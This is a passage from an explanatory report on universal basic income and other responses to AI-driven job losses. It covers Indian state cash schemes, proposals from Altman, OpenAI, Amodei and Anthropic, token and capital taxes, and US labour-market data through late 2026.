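| Madhya Pradesh | ₹1,250 | ₹187 billion |
| Tamil Nadu | ₹1,000 | ₹138 billion |
| Odisha | ₹833 | ₹101 billion |

Selecting recipients has proved difficult. After an audit, Maharashtra cut the number of women in its scheme from 23.8 million to 15.7 million, removing those who were ineligible, had died or had not complied with the rules. Under a true UBI, the state would have to check only that each recipient was alive, entitled to live there and claiming once.

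Ghosh and Shagishna K used bank records to compare nearly 31,000 recipients in Maharashtra with about 14,000 women whose family income was slightly too high to qualify. They estimate that the scheme raised recipients' monthly spending by ₹1,349 and their average bank balance by ₹6,884. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because a woman who spends ₹1,349 of each monthly ₹1,500 payment would save only about ₹2,600 over the 17 months of data. Families may have started to run more of their money through the woman's account, which would also help explain why relatives' recorded spending fell by 49%. The records measure withdrawals, not household consumption, so they are better evidence that women use the accounts than of how much better off their families are.

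The payments are already straining state budgets. Of the 12 states that Singh examined, six expected their day-to-day spending to exceed their revenue in 2025-26. Karnataka expected a deficit of 0.6% of its output, but would have had a surplus of 0.3% without the payments. Jharkhand planned to spend 12% of its day-to-day budget on its scheme.

Governments will also find it hard to stop paying. In Assam, Madhya Pradesh, Jharkhand and Maharashtra, the ruling party or alliance won the next state election after launching such a scheme, according to IDS, a British development research institute. Bihar's government promised eligible women ₹10,000 to start a business before the November 2025 election, and ThePrint reports that many people think this helped it win. The ministry's economists had suggested starting with women as a cheaper first step towards a UBI. The states did something similar,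 but mostly added the payments to existing subsidies, as the economists had feared.

### Profits in America, job losses in Bengaluru

Even a generous American UBI would do nothing for a displaced worker in Bengaluru. Altman's 2021 plan, for example, would have paid only American citizens. Suppose an American bank pays a Bengaluru company $10 million a year to process paperwork, then switches to an AI model that does the work for $2 million. The bank's savings and the AI company's profit would both be taxable mainly in the United States. India would lose $10 million a year in exports, along with the wages funded by that money and the tax on those wages.

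A token tax would not solve this problem by itself. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, proposed one in August 2026, along with tax credits for companies that retrain their staff, according to Business Today's *'AI Jobocalypse'* (2026). Rajan thought IT services and back offices were at risk but expected a gradual transition. If India taxed AI use within its borders, it would collect money when an Indian company automated its own offices. But the user in the example above is an American bank, so a 3% tax on its $2 million of AI use would raise $60,000 for the American government and nothing for India.

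Some supporters of UBI have suggested an "automation dividend", a tax on part of the productivity gains from AI that would help fund an income floor for displaced workers. In *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, an article on BIEN's website, Mureithi (2026) describes the idea and names India, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines among the countries where outsourcing jobs are at risk. Mureithi calls the cost of a meaningful UBI a major political obstacle. It would be an even larger one if the countries that collected the tax had to send the proceeds abroad.

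If the $750 billion a year that Altman's 2021 levy might raise from AI and related companies were divided equally among the world's eight billion people, each would get about $94. At 90 rupees to the dollar, that would cover some 70% of the updated Indian payment of ₹11,800. Amodei's 3% token tax would provide only about $11 each. Because Americans are about 4% of the world's population, the US government would have to send abroad about 96 cents of every dollar it collected.

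India could avoid that negotiation by buying shares in foreign AI companies, in line with Korinek and Lockwood's advice that governments acquire stakes early. If those companies were worth the $30 trillion Amodei has imagined, a 1% stake would cost $300 billion. A 5% annual return on that stake would pay each Indian about $11 a year. The shares would help much more if their prices rose a great deal after India bought them.

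### Objections and replies in 2026

Three weeks before the summit, the government published an Economic Survey that was much less sympathetic to unconditional cash than the 2017 survey. Down To Earth's *Economic Survey 2026* reports that the government's survey recommended time limits and conditions, such as sending children to school. The survey cited a review of 72 cash programmes in 34 poorer countries, which found that people ate better and consumed more but did not consistently escape poverty for good. It also warned that the states' payments were leaving less money for public investment and that such schemes could discourage women from taking jobs.

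The 2017 survey had reached the opposite conclusion about work from seven trials in six developing countries, though most of those programmes attached conditions to the payments. The usual conditions would do little to help someone who has lost a job to AI. Sending children to school does not restore a lost office job, and a requirement to retrain helps only if employers want the new skills.

IDS accepts that cash can give women immediate relief and restore some dignity to those who depend on their husbands for money, but points to research showing that cash can't offset deep inequalities without investment in care services. This supports funding both, although a state that already spends a tenth of its budget on cash may have to choose between them.

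Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, objects to the idea itself. In October 2026 he called UBI "unimaginative and dystopian", according to Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu Calls Universal Basic Income 'Dystopian'* (2026). He accepts that AI threatens intellectual jobs, but he doesn't want people to depend on handouts. He thinks they will always have plenty to do in caring for others and for nature, and in culture and spiritual life. But much of this work pays badly or not at all. The ministry's economists used that fact to argue for UBI in 2017, saying it would recognise unpaid contributions such as women's work at home. They added that inheritance already gives the rich an income without work. Mureithi answers the worry about idleness with evidence from Alaska's dividend and a guaranteed income pilot in Stockton, California, but neither paid enough to replace a salary.

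Gupta and Singh were more concerned about the speed of automation. They want social protection at the centre of AI policy, and they think India should be willing to refuse some uses of AI even when these would raise productivity. Their main example is the handloom weavers of Varanasi, whose patterns AI-driven looms can now copy far more cheaply. They want the government to decide whether to automate such a craft and on what timetable, whereas Nilekani had come to the summit to spread AI faster. India could enforce such a decision in Varanasi, but it cannot control whether an American bank replaces its contractors in Bengaluru.

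## How their proposals diverged after the summit, March to December 2026

After the summit, Altman and Amodei moved in opposite directions on basic income. Altman had promoted the idea for a decade, but in the spring of 2026 he said he believed in it less than before and wanted people to own part of AI instead. Amodei had always considered a UBI insufficient, but in June he named it as one way to support people if AI permanently reduced the demand for their work. He wanted governments to try several cheaper measures first. Funding for either proposal is still far off. A 3% token tax on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would currently cover about a thousandth of the cost of paying every American adult $1,000 a month.

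### Altman on labour and capital

On 11 March, three weeks after his keynote, Altman spoke in Washington at an infrastructure conference run by the investment company BlackRock. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, he said capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this balance would change if people in many jobs found it hard to "outwork a GPU". Altman had used almost the same phrase in New Delhi, but there he went on to say that people always find better things to do. In Washington he was talking about bargaining power. Someone who earns $60,000 can press for a raise if a replacement would cost $70,000, but not if an AI model can do the job for $10,000.

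Altman offered no remedy. "I don't think anyone knows what to do," he said, adding that if there were an easy answer that everyone accepted, somebody would have adopted it already. He expected a painful adjustment over the next few years, though the previous December he had said he was not a long-term pessimist about jobs.

He also wanted AI to become "too cheap to meter", and thought prices in general might keep falling. Lower prices would make any cash payment go further. But cheaper AI could make the payment harder to fund through a tax on AI, since a percentage of sales would raise little if AI were nearly free, unless people used vastly more of it.

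### OpenAI's plan for a public wealth fund

On 6 April OpenAI published 13 pages of economic proposals. The accompanying announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes them as early, exploratory ideas for others to build on or challenge. The company offered grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credit for using its models, to people who would develop such ideas. By June it had received more than 400 responses.

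The main proposal was a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI creates, including people with no money in financial markets, according to a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to fund it, whereas Altman had named a tax rate and a yearly payment in his 2021 essay.

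OpenAI suggested higher capital gains taxes on the richest, corporate taxes on lasting profits from AI, and taxes "related to automated labor". The Decoder reports that the taxes were meant to keep Social Security and healthcare funded. OpenAI also wanted incentives for companies that keep and train their workers.

To set up such a fund, a government first has to acquire assets by buying them, accepting donations or collecting company taxes in shares. It invests the assets and pays citizens part of the return. The rest stays in the fund so that its value keeps up with inflation and population growth.

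The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) compares the proposal to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Since 1976 Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the fund. Managers invest the money worldwide, and the state may spend the earnings but not the deposits. In 2024 the fund held about $80 billion, or more than $100,000 per resident.

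Alaska's dividend was only $992 in 2020 and $3,284 in 2022. The state's legislature decides every year how to divide the available money between payments to residents and public spending such as schools and roads. A national fund would face the same competition for its earnings, and the competition would be greater if AI had reduced revenue from taxes on wages.

Alaska also had an easier start because the state owned the oil and could charge companies for extracting it, whereas the American government does not own OpenAI's models. Alaska invested its oil income broadly, which protects residents if the oil business declines. A fund made up mainly of donated AI shares would leave citizens exposed to a single industry.

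Futurism objects that the plan would tie the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts when governments could be expanding tested programmes such as unemployment insurance. A fund can soften the swings by basing payouts on its average value over several years. If it is worth $100 billion for four years and $60 billion in the fifth, a payout of 4% of its current value would fall from $4 billion to $2.4 billion, while 4% of the five-year average would fall only to $3.68 billion. The average-based payout would keep falling if the market did not recover. OpenAI's proposal would allow the fund to invest in companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.

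A good argument for holding some AI shares anyway is that they would probably do best in the same future in which AI displaces the most workers, so they would pay out when people needed the money. This works only if AI companies keep the gains. If competition forces them to sell AI at close to cost, workers could lose their jobs while the shares stagnate, because the gains would go to the businesses that use AI or to their customers. A fund that owned a slice of the whole economy would be safer.

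### Why Altman prefers ownership

In May, Altman told Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic that he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once had and did not think fixed cash payments would be enough on their own (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He preferred a public wealth fund or universal basic compute, his 2024 idea of giving everyone a share of AI computing capacity.

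He had explained this preference more fully in an interview the year before. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, he spoke of "universal basic wealth" and said people wanted agency and a stake in the future, which a monthly cheque would not give them. He also suggested dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among everyone on Earth, which he called a crazy idea. A worker in Bengaluru would receive as much as one in San Francisco, which no American wealth fund would offer.

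His preference makes sense if AI causes the economy to grow very fast. Someone who receives a fixed $1,000 a month falls further behind everyone else each year, while someone who owns a share of the growth keeps up. But a government can get the same result with cash by setting a UBI at, say, a tenth of national output per adult. The payment would rise with the economy, and nobody would need to guess which companies would do well.

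Ownership might be harder to take away than a payment, because a politician can cut next year's payment more easily than confiscate shares that people hold in their own names. A common fund like Alaska's lacks this protection, since the legislature controls the dividend. With personal accounts, however, a person who sells the shares in an emergency gets no further income from them.

Shares and computing capacity also suit OpenAI better than a tax on its revenue would. People who own part of an AI company have a reason to oppose rules that would hold it back. Tech Policy Press makes a related complaint that the April proposals would build OpenAI more deeply into the economy while governments paid for the expansion. One proposal was a "right to AI", under which governments might subsidise access much as they had for electricity and the internet.

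A former Senate staff member made a more practical criticism. She told Fortune (2026) that nobody had built real mechanisms to carry out these ideas, all of which she had heard at Senate meetings on AI in 2023 and 2024. She did not think the ideas themselves were wrong.

### A public stake in OpenAI

Altman had already privately offered the Trump administration equity in OpenAI in 2025, Semafor reported. A person familiar with the talks described the proposal as a cross between Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts, the new federal investment accounts for children. A fund like Alaska's would pay everyone a dividend from a common pool, while individual accounts would put shares in each person's name.

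Senator Bernie Sanders wanted much more, and on 2 June he announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a public wealth fund. Altman met Sanders soon afterwards, at his own initiative, and Cappelletti and Kim (2026) called the overture perhaps surprising. The two men agreed that the public should own part of AI, but offering a small stake is very different for a company from losing half its stock.

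President Trump also liked the general idea. He expected AI companies to agree to give something back, and told reporters that the public would become very rich (Fortune, 2026). Semafor quotes him as saying that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called Sanders's proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026).

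By early July the talks were about the government possibly taking a 5% stake in OpenAI, with the aim of getting other AI companies to give up a similar share. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the discussions very preliminary and pointed out a conflict of interest. A government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial reason not to restrict the company's models. The conflict would be worse under the regulation Amodei proposed in June, which would let the government block a model it judged too dangerous.

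The stake would also be worth very little to each person. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that OpenAI was valued at about $850 billion and that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public a share. The table is based on a hypothetical fund that divides 4% of its value among 270 million adults each year. The third and fourth rows use $30 trillion, the combined value Amodei had imagined for all AI and related companies.

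| What the fund owns | Value | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $6 |
| 50% of OpenAI | $425 billion | $63 |
| 5% of AI and related companies worth $30 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $222 |
| 50% of the same companies | $15 trillion | $2,222 |
| Enough assets to pay $1,000 a month | $81 trillion | $12,000 |

The $81 trillion in the last row comes to $300,000 per adult and is well over Altman's 2021 valuation of all American companies, $50 trillion. A half stake in OpenAI would have to grow about 190-fold to be worth $81 trillion. Long before it grew that much, a public stake could give people a useful bonus and some sense of ownership, but it would not replace their wages.

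### Amodei's three steps

Amodei set out his position in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with the web page where Anthropic published its own proposals. He thought there was a decent possibility that AI would cause large and lasting job losses despite everyone's efforts. In that case, he expected very fast growth and very high inequality, and thought the hard part would be sharing the gains.

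As in January, his first step was better data, and he wanted governments to track job losses from AI much more closely.

The second step was to keep people in work. He suggested tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, wage insurance, training grants and better ways of matching people to jobs. He accepted that these would cost money and make markets less efficient, but expected productivity gains from AI to make up for it.

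Tax credits for keeping staff can cost a lot for each job they save. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees plans to lay off 100. A credit of $5,000 for each person it keeps costs $5 million if it keeps everyone, or $50,000 for each job saved. In its Economic Policy Framework, published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) would limit the credit to workers who move into substantially different roles when their employer adopts AI. That would exclude most of the 900 whose jobs were safe, although a company could relabel existing jobs as new ones. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can attract fraud and prop up unproductive companies.

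Under the wage insurance in Amodei's essay, someone whose pay falls from $60,000 a year to $40,000 would receive the full $20,000 difference. Anthropic's version has a time limit and a cap. Limits seem sensible, because a worker who always gets the full difference has no reason to hold out for $50,000 instead of $40,000, and employers could offer less. Anthropic cites American research in which wage insurance got more people into work and paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. It also cites less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. None of these programmes helps someone who can't find another job.

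Amodei's third step was for job losses that turned out to be large and permanently reduced the demand for labour. In that case, he thought it would probably be necessary to give long-term income support to "a significant fraction of the labor force". He named UBI as one possible mechanism, which governments could fund through "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He also mentioned investment accounts for everyone.

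This was a clear change from his January essay, which did not include UBI among its remedies for job losses, but it was still far from a proposal to introduce it. He gave no amount or tax rate, and payments to displaced workers alone would also count as long-term support for a fraction of the labour force.

The condition is hard to apply because nobody can tell at the time whether a fall in the demand for labour is permanent. American unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, during the pandemic, and was back below 4% by the end of 2021. A government could leave people without support for years if it waits for proof that jobs are not coming back, but it might create a permanent programme for a temporary problem if it acts at the first sharp rise in unemployment.

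Amodei thought it was ultimately more important for people to find meaning and purpose than to receive money. He thought policy could not solve that problem directly, but could slow job losses and support people while society worked on an answer. Altman's case for ownership also started from the belief that people need more than a cheque, but Amodei did not suggest that shares in AI would give people a purpose.

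### Anthropic's unemployment thresholds

In its framework Anthropic turned these steps into a plan for the United States, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, easier occupational licensing, better job matching |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have run out of benefits or can't find a first job |
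| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, public investment in work such as care and teaching; UBI and public wealth funds as options to study |

At 10% unemployment, graduates who have never had a job could receive the monthly payments. They would first have to document a job search, so the payments are neither a UBI nor a guaranteed income. People could get more by taking jobs in areas with shortages, such as healthcare and child care.

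At that level, Anthropic would also support government rules to slow the pace at which companies displace workers. The rules would have to apply to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. The proposal is surprising because such rules could reduce Anthropic's sales. OpenAI had proposed some of the same ideas in April, including incentives to retain workers and safety nets that expand automatically, so the two companies' proposals overlap more than their leaders' remarks on UBI suggest.

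Both companies also want to give people assets. Anthropic would open the federal accounts for children to young adults and workers in exposed occupations as well, and eventually to everyone of working age. Current rules allow the accounts to hold only index funds, but Anthropic would let them hold shares in AI companies and let people withdraw money to retrain or move. It wants to begin while unemployment is still low, because investments need time to grow. At 5% a year, a deposit of $1,000 becomes about $2,650 in 20 years but only about $1,100 in two. Anthropic concedes that the accounts could not make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

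In the worst case, Anthropic would keep extending unemployment insurance but gradually move everyone towards the same payment. It argues that after several years, paying people according to their former earnings becomes hard to justify. A common payment would also ease a move to something like a UBI. But Anthropic does not recommend one, saying it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this scenario.

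Anthropic does not say which historical peak it means. Unemployment reached 14.8% in 2020 and about 25% in the Great Depression. In today's labour force of roughly 170 million, those rates would put 25 million and 42 million people out of work. Because unemployment figures can leave out much of the damage, Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labour force participation and the labour share, but it sets no thresholds for them.

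The framework is for the United States only, though Anthropic says its principles are global. Just 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection, according to the framework. Amodei suggested in his essay that democracies coordinate their economic support, because an employment crisis in one country can spread to others. He did not propose sharing the tax revenue, so the programmer in Bengaluru would still depend on what India could afford.

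Anthropic committed $350 million alongside the framework. Of this, $200 million will fund trials and evaluations of promising policies, and $150 million will fund a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. The total is about two days' revenue at the company's rate in the third quarter of 2026, but it could still pay for several studies the size of OpenResearch's, including one that tests payments on people who have lost their jobs to AI.

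### What $1,000 a month would cost

Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output and three-fifths of federal revenue in 2025. If the better-off half of adults returned their full $12,000 in higher taxes, the net cost would be $1.62 trillion.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. The Next Web reported the same month that OpenAI took in $10 billion. At that rate the two companies together would earn $108 billion a year. The 3% token tax that Amodei had floated in 2025 would raise $3.24 billion of that annually, or $12 per adult, which is a thousandth of the cost of the payments. A year of the two companies' entire revenue would fund the payments for only 12 days.

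This calculation leaves out Google, Microsoft, Meta and every other AI seller. It also uses a single quarter's revenue from two fast-growing companies. Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and OpenAI's had almost tripled. Even if the taxable revenue grew tenfold, each adult would get only $120 a year. A 3% tax could cover the full cost only if AI revenue reached $108 trillion, more than three times current US GDP.

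Neither company made an operating profit in the quarter, so a tax on profits would have raised nothing from either. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, and OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. A 3% tax on revenue would have cost Anthropic $510 million and nearly doubled its loss, unless it passed the tax on to customers.

The same revenue gives a rough value for universal basic compute. If American adults received equal shares of everything the two companies sell worldwide, each would get services that now sell for about $400 a year.

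Amodei would reply that he was describing a much richer economy. He expected fast growth to "create the tax base for shared prosperity", and it could if growth is fast enough. At 10% a year, American output would double in a little over seven years, from about $31 trillion to $62 trillion. The government could then fund the whole $3.24 trillion with slightly more than a tenth of the additional output. The tax would have to be broad, since most of the new income might go to companies that use AI rather than those that sell it.

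Even with fast growth, people could lose their jobs several years before the economy doubles, and Anthropic warns that the American government may enter this period with large deficits. The company considers borrowing a reasonable way to pay for a temporary surge in unemployment, but not for a permanent programme.

At 10% unemployment, paying $1,000 a month only to the 17 million Americans out of work would cost $204 billion a year, a sixteenth as much as the UBI. This is a strong argument for Amodei's order of steps. A UBI becomes more attractive once so many people have lost earnings that deciding who qualifies is slow and unfair.

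### Objections to the taxes

Economists have several objections to a token tax. Businesses buy most AI to produce something else, and the standard advice is to tax what people consume rather than the tools used to make it. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees gave the classic proof in 1971, assuming among other things that the government can tax every final product. A tax on tools can lead a company to choose a less efficient way of working, and it can build up in prices as goods pass from one business to the next.

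A 3% token tax would not protect many jobs. If a company can replace a $60,000 employee with $6,000 of AI, the tax adds only $180. A rate high enough to change that decision would also discourage uses of AI that displace nobody, such as a doctor checking a diagnosis. Companies that run free models on their own computers would not be buying tokens to tax. *Token Taxes* argues that governments could enforce the tax through systems that track AI computing, but those would work better for large data centres than for a server in an office.

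Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing highly autonomous AI like harvesting a fish stock. If a government taxes too much early on, less remains to grow, and it collects less later. How much it should tax depends on how heavily people weigh the present against the future, and someone who lost a job last month would give the present more weight than someone planning for 2050.

Amodei's other suggestion, a higher capital gains tax, would reach the people who profit most from rising AI shares. Its main drawback is that investors owe nothing until they sell. They can keep the shares and borrow against them, and under American law their heirs do not pay tax on gains from before the owner's death. Revenue also drops when markets fall, which might be when more people need help. If Americans sold assets at a total gain of $1.5 trillion in a year, raising the rate by ten percentage points would bring in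 $150 billion, or about $560 per adult. The actual revenue would be lower because many people would put off selling.

The tax that Amodei proposed might also not apply to most of the equity held by Anthropic's own founders. Fortune reported, after the company filed to go public in October, that all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and that the company's structure would let them do so while keeping their majority of votes on most matters. Donors generally pay no capital gains tax on shares they give to charity. The founders would still give up the money, but they would choose where it went. Donations on any plausible scale could not replace a tax, since $100 billion would come to a one-time payment of $370 per adult.

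OpenAI's corporate tax on lasting AI profits would spare unprofitable companies, which is fairer to young businesses but would raise little for now. It would also require officials to decide how much of a bank's profit came from AI and how much from lending. A tax on automated labour would be even harder to define. A chatbot that replaces a call centre worker might count, but it is less obvious whether a spreadsheet or a self-service till should. But Anthropic cites research suggesting that slowing automation can reduce the harm to workers, so some economists would defend a temporary tax of this kind even though it makes production less efficient.

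Anthropic also lists consumption taxes, which Korinek and Lockwood favour. They are hard to avoid and collect money from rich people who live on their wealth. Combined with a UBI, they would leave most poor people better off, despite the usual objection that they take a larger share of income from the poor, who spend nearly everything they have. With a 10% tax, a person who spends $20,000 before tax pays $2,000 and receives a $12,000 UBI. After the tax, that $12,000 buys only what about $10,900 did before.

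An advantage of taking shares once, as Sanders proposed, is that companies can't avoid it by changing how they work. But investors would have to believe that it would happen only once. If they expected the government to take more shares later, they would pay less for shares in the next AI company, and some might invest in another country.

### Since September

Coverage in late November still relied on statements the two men had made months earlier. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) describes Altman as wanting people to own a share of the productivity AI generates, much as he had put it in 2024. *Dario Amodei Suggested That Hyper-Addictive Video Games Could Be Used* (Wilkins, 2026) cites Amodei's June essay and calls him one of the chief proponents of UBI, which is a generous reading of a conditional passage a few sentences long.

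Wilkins was writing about a Wall Street Journal profile of Amodei and his sister. The profile reported that before Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, he argued to colleagues that immersive video games could calm the unrest that would follow mass unemployment. It is unclear whether he still thinks so.

Mureithi also repeats the futurist Martin Ford's argument that if jobs no longer give people money to spend, something else must, or businesses will run out of customers. This is a good reason for a government to support incomes, but a weak one for any single company to contribute voluntarily. A company that pays an extra dollar in tax gets back only what recipients spend on its own products, perhaps a few cents, while its competitors gain from the rest. AI companies might therefore all agree that the public needs an income, but each prefer that someone else pay for it.

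## Jobs, incomes and politics by December 2026

By December 2026, American data did not show the large and permanent fall in demand for labour that Amodei had made his condition for considering a UBI. Employers had become reluctant to hire office workers, especially young ones, but they were not laying people off in large numbers. Workers' share of national income was the lowest on record, though its decline began long before generative AI. The United States still had no national basic income.

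### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps people retrain and change jobs, published a study of office work in the United States. They found that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than they would have expected from its growth before the pandemic, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

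The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. That trend would give about 33.4 million jobs today, but the actual number is about 31.9 million, or 4.5% fewer. Employment in these jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That decline accounts for roughly half of the 1.5 million shortfall, and the remaining 800,000 or so are jobs that would have been added if the trend had continued.

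Any estimate like this depends heavily on the assumed trend. This table shows how the gap changes if, without AI, white-collar jobs would have grown a little slower or faster than the old trend over the seven years since 2019.

| Yearly growth compared with the 2005–19 path | Jobs expected now | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points faster | 34.0 million | 2.1 million |
| The same | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
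| 0.25 points slower | 32.8 million | 0.9 million |
| 0.5 points slower | 32.2 million | 0.3 million |

Growth would probably have slowed anyway. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring surge, and the timing also points to those causes. A summary on the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) page dates the job losses in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services to late 2022. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that November, so it can't have started the decline. By then the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had raised interest rates from near zero to almost 4% in eight months. AI may have prolonged a slump that began for other reasons.

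The study's researchers say that companies aren't laying these workers off: "They're not being hired in the first place." This explains how the shortfall can coexist with the lowest new claims for unemployment benefit in decades, since a graduate who has never had a job generally can't claim. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) links to the low claims as a sign of a resilient labour market. They are strong evidence against mass layoffs, but they provide almost no evidence about hiring.

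Even if the figure of 1.5 million jobs is accurate, it is less than 1% of the American labour force. If everyone who might have held one of those jobs were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 0.9 points higher, though many of them have presumably found other work. The gap is large enough to hurt a generation of graduates, but it would not bring unemployment close to the 10% to 20% that Amodei warned of in 2025.

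### Young workers

Job advertisements give a somewhat better test of AI's role because they allow a comparison between industries. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. An industry that usually advertised 30 entry-level jobs in every 100 would have advertised 28 or 29. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. The drop is small, and the industries that use AI most, such as software, also hired most heavily in 2021 and 2022, which raises the average.

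Stronger evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. It found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks itself rather than helping people do them. Pay changed little.

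The 16% decline is measured relative to young workers in unexposed jobs. If their number had grown from 100 to 105, the number in exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 88. The researchers controlled for shocks to each employer, so a company that froze all its hiring because of interest rates should not produce the result. They got similar results after leaving out technology firms and jobs that people can do from home.

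MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) raises the obvious alternative explanation, that employers hired too many people in the boom after the pandemic and then cut back. The controls account for much of this, but maybe not all. A bank that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 might later cut back on them in particular, and a control for the bank's overall hiring would miss that. But it would be an odd coincidence if employers across many industries had overhired mainly in the jobs that AI can do.

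Entry-level jobs may also be changing while still being called entry-level. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, describes research by the consultancy PwC on employers that now ask for so much more in these roles that beginners can't get them. If so, a count of entry-level postings would understate the problem.

Anthropic's own economists reached a milder conclusion in March 2026. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. They also found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, but that result was barely statistically significant. The study does not rule out displacement, because people who move to a worse job or stop looking for work do not add to unemployment.

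Evidence from Denmark is more reassuring. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbots to official records of pay and hours in 11 occupations. They reported in 2025 that they could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much work alone.

These findings are reasonably consistent. AI had probably begun to reduce the hiring of young people for some office jobs, but had done little to people already in them. This could be the beginning of what Amodei fears, or it could stop there if employers find that they need to hire juniors to have senior staff later.

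### Pay, profits and productivity

According to International Business Times, employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production, in the third quarter of 2026. If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half of that income.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a different labour share, which covers the business sector and includes an estimate for the work of the self-employed. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that this share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second. The 0.9-point drop in the second quarter equals more than two years of decline at the average rate since 2000, about 0.4 points a year. Corporate profits rose by 9% in the same quarter.

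Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, discussed the decline at Yale University on 12 November. He said it began in 2001, sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Part of the decline comes from changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Barr named three explanations from the research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer competing companies, and workers with less bargaining power. Only the first involves automation, and generative AI can have contributed only to the last few years of the 25-year decline.

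AI can also reduce the labour share without replacing anybody. The economist Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that spending on AI is crowding out investment in housing construction and manufacturing. A data centre is expensive and employs very few people, far fewer than a factory or office building that costs the same. Krugman expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

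This explanation matters for Amodei's condition because the effect need not be permanent. If investors stopped building data centres, some of the money would go back to houses and factories and demand for construction workers would recover, but that would not help workers whose tasks AI can now do.

Workers' pay can rise even while their share falls, but over the past year pay rose more slowly than prices. Private-sector wages and salaries rose 3.1% over the year to September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026), but fell 0.6% after inflation. Someone on $60,000 lost about $360 of purchasing power. Union members' wages rose 4.3%, more than inflation, while other workers' wages rose 3.0%. That difference fits the bargaining explanation, although union contracts often set pay years ahead and union members work in different industries. Inflation alone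 can also lower real wages, as it did in 2021 and 2022.

Productivity, or output per hour, should be the clearest sign of machines replacing people. In the third quarter it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, while unit labour costs, what companies pay workers per unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The labour share is unit labour costs divided by the price of output. If prices rose by 2% over a year while unit labour costs fell by 0.7%, the labour share would shrink by about 2.6%, from 52.8% to 51.4%.

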